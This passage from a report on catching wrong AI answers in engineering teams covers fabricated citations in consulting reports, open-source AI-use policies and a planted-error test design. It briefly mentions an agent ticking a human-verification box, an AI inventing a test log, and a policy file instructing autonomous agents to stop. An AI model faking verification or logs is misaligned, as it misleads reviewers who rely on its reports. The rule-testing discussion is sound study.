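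The case illustrates how a group can take silence for agreement. Deloitte's staff, its reviewers and the officials who received the report could each assume that someone else had opened the sources. The case doesn't show who checked what, so this account of their reasoning is a guess. Still, several rounds of professional approval did not guarantee that anyone had tried to find a cited book.

Similar cases have followed. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a report on a shortage of nurses and doctors, written for a Canadian province, which cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. Real names make a fake reference more convincing, but they also let readers check it with the researchers named. According to *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026), the consulting firm KPMG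 withdrew a report about AI agents after GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, analysed its citations. In October 2026, Western Australia was seeking a refund from Deloitte for a report on universities. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the report had fake references and wrong sums.

Outsiders found the errors in the Australian federal report and the KPMG report. That may partly reflect which cases become public, since a firm that catches an invented reference before publication has no reason to announce it. For the same reason, few public accounts describe a wrong AI answer spreading inside an engineering team, and outside readers like Rudge don't see the team's tickets and chat messages.

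A fake reference is also easier to expose than a wrong diagnosis, because you only have to check whether the book exists. The ticket's "connection limit reached" was true but didn't explain the outage, so confirming it wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

### Correcting every copy

Once someone discovers the lock, a reply in the channel will correct the original message but not the ticket, the incident report or the troubleshooting guide. If the error has reached five places and the team has an 80% chance of finding each one, it has a 33% chance of finding all five. One remaining copy can mislead the next engineer, and it could also mislead an AI agent that searches company documents before answering. The agent would then repeat ChatGPT's old guess and cite the company's own guide as the source.

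An AI answer is much easier to trace if people link to it instead of copying it. If a ticket links to the chat message containing the answer, and a report and a guide link to the ticket, anyone can follow the links and see that all three depend on one unchecked answer. A correction to the ticket then reaches everyone who follows the link. If people have already copied the text, the team can search for its wording but will miss rephrased versions.

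The team also has to trace what people did because of the answer. The connection limit is still higher than it was, and somebody may have applied the same change to other databases. The team has to trace any later work that builds on the answer too, as with OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts.

Replacing a bad source does not fix the claim it was supposed to support. Rudge observed that the corrected Deloitte report sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, and inferred that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. A team that finds a fake citation should therefore check whether anything supports the claim before looking for a better citation.

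A correction also works better when it gives another cause. In a 1994 experiment by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read messages about a warehouse fire. They were first told that flammable materials in a closet were to blame, and later that the closet had been empty. Many readers went on using the materials to explain the fire, but they did so less when the correction included another cause. "It wasn't the connection limit" is therefore a weaker correction than "An update had locked the orders table, and the connections were waiting for it."

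That experiment tested individuals reading a story, and none of the group experiments tested how well teams correct an AI answer after acting on it. A company could find out from its own records by taking ten diagnoses that turned out to be wrong, searching for every place where they still appear, and counting how many of those places include the correction.

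## Setting team rules and testing whether they work

After a team traces a wrong diagnosis through its ticket, incident report and troubleshooting guide, it will probably want a rule to prevent the next one. Open-source projects publish rules on AI that it can copy, but evidence on whether those rules help anyone catch an error is much scarcer.

### From bans to conditions

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, made one of the earliest rules in December 2022, when it temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT within days of the chatbot's release. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes the moderators' reason, that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low". That reason weakens as models improve. *Unraveling the Impact* used Reddit as a comparison and found that Stack Overflow's users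 wrote their answers differently after the ban. But it measured language and votes, and a convincing wrong answer can win votes, so we still don't know whether a larger share of answers was correct after the ban.

Most projects with a policy now allow AI on certain conditions. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026) searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, added 36 well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 policies. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9% forbid it. An earlier study of 118 policies, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), found that 78% were permissive. The two studies used different samples and categories, so the difference may not mean that projects are becoming more permissive. Only 245 of the 2,000 popular projects (12%) had a policy.

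*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) examined what such policies are for. Projects use them to protect their maintainers' limited attention, keep someone accountable for each change and leave newcomers a way to learn. A company team shares these concerns, but it doesn't receive work from strangers as open-source projects do. Many of the projects' policies threaten to close a pull request without review or to ban its author, and a team of six can't treat a colleague that way.

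The main kinds of rule target different failures:

| Rule | Failure it targets | Main cost | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI answers | Wrong answers arrive faster than people can check them | The team loses right answers too | Deleting "ChatGPT says" |
| Disclosure | Colleagues take an AI answer for the sender's own finding | The sender may lose trust | Staying silent, or adding the same line to everything |
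| Named person who answers for the work | The sender blames the AI | Newcomers find it harder to take part | Giving a name without doing a check |
| Proof of testing | Nobody has tried to disprove the answer | Producing and reading the proof takes time | Posting a test that could not have failed |
| Limit on size or number | Reviewers have too much to read | Work waits in a queue | Splitting one change into several |

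### What each rule can prevent

A ban on AI output is easiest to defend when no check could show whether the output is acceptable. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) covers the rules of 67 projects, including QEMU, a program that imitates one computer on another. QEMU declines AI-generated code because the code's copyright status is unsettled, and testing can't resolve that. A ban on AI diagnoses is harder to defend because a short query can expose a wrong one.

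Bans are also hard to enforce. *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it*, a blog post about a compiler project, quotes one commenter's warning that "Unenforceable rules that punish honesty breed dishonesty." Another replied that people who break the rules eventually slip up. That is plausible for someone who must answer questions about their code for years, but much less so for someone who sends a one-line chat message that nobody mentions again.

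Some projects ban only agents that work without human supervision. The policy file for llama.cpp, a program for running language models, includes an instruction for these agents to stop and remove the project from their list of targets. The instruction works only if an agent reads and obeys it.

Disclosure is a more common requirement, appearing in 48.8% of the 281 policies, but contributors seldom seem to comply. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) covers eight scientific Python projects that all request disclosure. In the median project, only 4.56% of pull requests from 2026 disclosed AI use. Nobody knows how many of the others involved AI, so the figure doesn't show how many contributors hid their AI use. A high figure can also mislead. In another comparison in the same paper, half of one project's saved changes in 2026 carried a disclosure, but a single maintainer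 had made 1,107 of those 1,145 changes.

Vague wording is part of the problem. Some policies require disclosure only when AI use is "significant" or "substantial", and contributors can interpret those words as they like. The Godot game engine project presumes that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial unless someone shows otherwise. The connection limit is set on a single line, so a team that used this threshold would start by treating the outage change as trivial.

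Maintainers of Deno, a system for running programs, promise not to penalise people for using AI but reject pull requests if they suspect undisclosed use. This gives contributors a better reason to be honest than a rule that punishes all AI use. However, enforcement relies on the maintainers' suspicions, and people are poor at guessing who has used AI.

Software could record AI use without relying on anyone's honesty. *Tracybot* (Khval, Albu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that links generated code to the prompts behind it. Developers and students who evaluated the tool generally found it useful, but worried about storage and about managers using it to monitor staff. It works through one coding agent, so it would miss an answer that someone pasted from a browser. It also can't show a reviewer whether anybody checked the code.

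Accountability rules appear in 43.4% of the policies. Yang and colleagues quote the policy of CloudNativePG, a tool for managing databases, under which "The AI generated it" is "never an acceptable answer". Such a rule stops senders from blaming ChatGPT and may encourage them to check before posting. But it holds only the sender responsible and doesn't require anyone else to check.

Human verification can also be reduced to ticking a box. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) lists a proposal to add a human-verification checkbox to the pull request form of SymPy, a mathematics library, but an agent can tick the box as easily as a person can. Some of the developers whose posts Baltes and colleagues analysed suggested live code walkthroughs instead. These are harder to fake because the author has to answer questions, but they require two people to be available at the same time.

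A rule requiring proof of testing comes closest to what the outage team needed. Kornia, a computer vision library, requires contributors to paste part of their test logs into any pull request that changes how the software works. Other projects are moving toward similar rules. In one policy revision that Hora and colleagues found, the maintainer described the purpose as "require proof that AI-assisted PRs actually work".

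The proof has to come from the right test, though. In the outage, a screenshot showing that the database had reached its connection limit would have satisfied a rule that required proof without specifying the test. An AI can also invent a log, so a link to an automated test run is better evidence than pasted text. But Yang and colleagues point out that projects that require full evidence for security reports may turn away weak but useful leads.

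Limits on the size or number of pull requests protect reviewers from overload. The team behind the coding tool Kilo Code asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at a time, but only 3 of the 281 policies contain a limit of this kind. Contributors can avoid a size limit by splitting one large change into several small ones, and reviewers may then miss how the pieces interact. These limits also would not have stopped a one-line change to the database.

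Yang and colleagues advise projects to identify their bottleneck before choosing a rule, and to add stricter controls gradually. In the outage, the bottleneck was that nobody ran the right check, which is a reason to combine proof of testing with a named person.

### Do policies change what people do?

Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich analysed 385 policies and their effects in *Making AI Visible, Not Vanished* (August 2026). According to Hora and colleagues, the paper associated adopting a policy with more disclosure, more maintainer engagement and richer interactions during review.

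Longer discussions, like the extra rounds of comments on AI-generated code, may not mean closer checking. Projects may also write a policy just when their maintainers start to worry about AI, and that worry could explain both the policy and the longer discussions. A team that wants fewer wrong answers to get through needs to count the ones that do.

### A sample rule for a team of six

The following rule is short enough to pin to the top of a channel:

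> Before we act on an AI answer, the sender names one other person to check it. The sender says what they asked the AI and what they have already checked. The checker runs something that could show the answer to be wrong, then posts what they ran, what came back and what is still unchecked. During an outage, a checker who can't start within five minutes names someone else. We will test this rule after three months and drop it if it doesn't help.

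In the outage, the engineer would have named the database specialist. The specialist would have posted the list of connections waiting for the orders table and added, "I haven't found out which job started the update." A colleague could then have looked for that job.

The rule names one checker to limit social loafing. It covers only answers that the team is about to act on, so people can still discuss ideas from ChatGPT freely. It includes changes that are easy to undo, such as raising the connection limit, because the harm in that case came from the time the team lost treating the wrong cause.

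If the team acts on eight AI answers a day and each check takes five minutes, the rule adds 40 minutes of work a day. Most of that work may fall on the one or two people who know the systems best, so the team should keep track of who does the checking. It should also watch for records that contain only "checked, looks fine", and for checkers who ask the same chatbot the same question. Either would suggest that the rule has become a formality.

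### Testing the rule with planted errors

To measure what share of errors it catches, a team needs to know how many there were, and the simplest way to know is to plant them. One person prepares a set of AI answers, some right and some wrong, and keeps a private list of which are wrong. Senders post the answers during practice incidents on a test copy of the system, and the others handle them as they would in a real incident.

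Everyone should agree to the test with planted errors beforehand, including the senders, who will be giving wrong answers under their own names. Without consent, people would learn that their colleagues sometimes deceive them, which could damage the team more than the errors the test is meant to catch. Planted errors must also be kept away from live systems, where somebody might act on one. Afterwards, the organiser should delete the practice messages so that a false diagnosis doesn't end up in the troubleshooting guide.

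The best planted errors come from the team's own history, because invented ones may be too easy to spot. A planted answer might blame the connection limit when the real cause is a lock, or present empty test runs as a real result. Right answers should outnumber wrong ones, because people search more carefully when errors are common. Even so, people who have agreed to a test will probably be more alert than usual and catch a larger share of the errors. The team can still compare two rules if people are equally alert under both.

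For each wrong answer, the organiser records whether the team caught it before acting on it. Raising a doubt that nobody follows up doesn't count as catching it. In Jarmak's account of coding agents, an advisory review can likewise reject a change without stopping it.

The organiser also records who caught each error. The rule is probably working if the named checkers catch most errors, but the named check may add little if other colleagues or automatic tests catch most of them. The time spent should include that of everyone who read or discussed the answer, not just the checker.

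When a team tests a rule, counting the right answers it rejects matters as much as counting the wrong ones it catches, because it could catch every error by rejecting everything. Suppose a new rule raises the catch rate from 60% to 75% but also raises the share of right answers rejected from 5% to 15%. If 8 of every 100 AI answers are wrong, the team catches 1.2 more errors and rejects 9.2 more right answers. Even before counting the time spent on checks, the rule is worthwhile only if missing an error does nearly eight times as much harm as rejecting a right answer.

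Finally, before recipients learn which answers were wrong, they can privately rate how much they would trust the sender's next diagnosis. If people who follow the rule and admit what they haven't checked get lower ratings, they will be tempted to stop admitting it.

A single team can't expect precise results. If it catches 12 of 20 planted errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If it then catches 15 of 20 under a new rule, the improvement could easily be luck. A test this small is more useful for finding out why errors got through. For example, the checker may have reread the log instead of querying the database.

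### Why counting reviews doesn't measure detection

Teams often count reviews, comments or approvals because their software already records them. But a review of a wrong answer counts the same whether the reviewer found the error or missed it, and some reviews and approvals come from AI systems. If managers set a target for the number of reviews, people can meet it by clicking "approve" more often.

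Counting the errors found is better, but it can still mislead. Suppose a team finds 12 of 20 errors in one month and 16 of 40 in the next. It finds a third more errors, but its catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. In everyday work the team would see only the 12 and the 16, because it doesn't know how many errors it missed.

Rechecking a random sample of past work doesn't help much either. In Jarmak's example of testing automatic graders, 1,000 pieces of work include 20 defects. A random sample of 100 will contain about two of them, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Planting errors avoids this problem because the organiser decides how many to include.

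### The missing experiment

Planted errors could also settle how citing AI affects checking. Many teams would handle the same practice incidents, and researchers would vary how the sender presents each diagnosis:

| Attribution | Message in the outage |
|---|---|
| None | "The connection limit is the cause." |
| Colleague | "Our database specialist says the connection limit is the cause." |
| AI | "ChatGPT says the connection limit is the cause." |
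| AI with checks listed | "ChatGPT says the connection limit is the cause. I've confirmed that we have reached the limit, but I haven't looked at what the connections are waiting for." |

In half of the teams, the sender would also name a colleague to check the diagnosis. That gives eight combinations. The main measure would be the share of wrong diagnoses that teams catch before acting on them. The researchers would also record the other measures from the planted-error test. Afterwards, they should ask participants whether they noticed the attribution, which Butler and colleagues did not do at Microsoft.

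The number of observations depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose teams catch 60% of errors without an attribution and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 45%. Conventionally, they would accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the experiment's power). These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula, which gives the number needed in each group:

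*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

To detect a fall of only 7.5 points, they would need about four times as many.

The formula assumes the observations are independent, which isn't true of people in the same team. Once one person lists the open connections and posts the result, all six know about the lock, but the team has made only one discovery. If each team has *m* members and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, researchers have to multiply the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With six members and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.5, so each group needs 425 people, or about 71 teams. If teammates always reach the same conclusion, the correlation is 1 and each group needs 170 teams, or 1,020 people.

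The experiment would be easier to run if each team handled several incidents. If every team received eight wrong diagnoses in random order, two with each attribution, 86 teams (516 people) would provide 172 observations per attribution. Because every team would see all four attributions, a team that is unusually good at finding errors would raise the catch rate for all four and wouldn't distort the comparison. The researchers should keep the right answers secret until the end, since a team that learns ChatGPT was wrong about one incident may be more suspicious in the next.

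Naming a checker is a habit that could carry over from one incident to another, so each team should either always name one or never name one. That leaves 43 teams and 344 observations on each side. If a team's results across its eight incidents have a correlation of 0.1, the 344 observations are equivalent to about 202 independent ones, which is enough. At 0.2, they are equivalent to only about 143, and the experiment would need 102 teams.

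Even this design would be too small to show whether naming a checker helps more with an AI answer than with a colleague's. Researchers would need about 340 independent observations in each of the four groups to detect a 15-point difference between those two benefits, so they should decide before starting which comparison matters most.

With two right diagnoses for every wrong one, each team would handle 24 incidents. At 15 minutes each, these would take six hours, which could be spread over several weeks. Few companies have 86 teams available, but several companies could run the same incidents and pool their results, provided that each one randomly chooses which of its teams name a checker.
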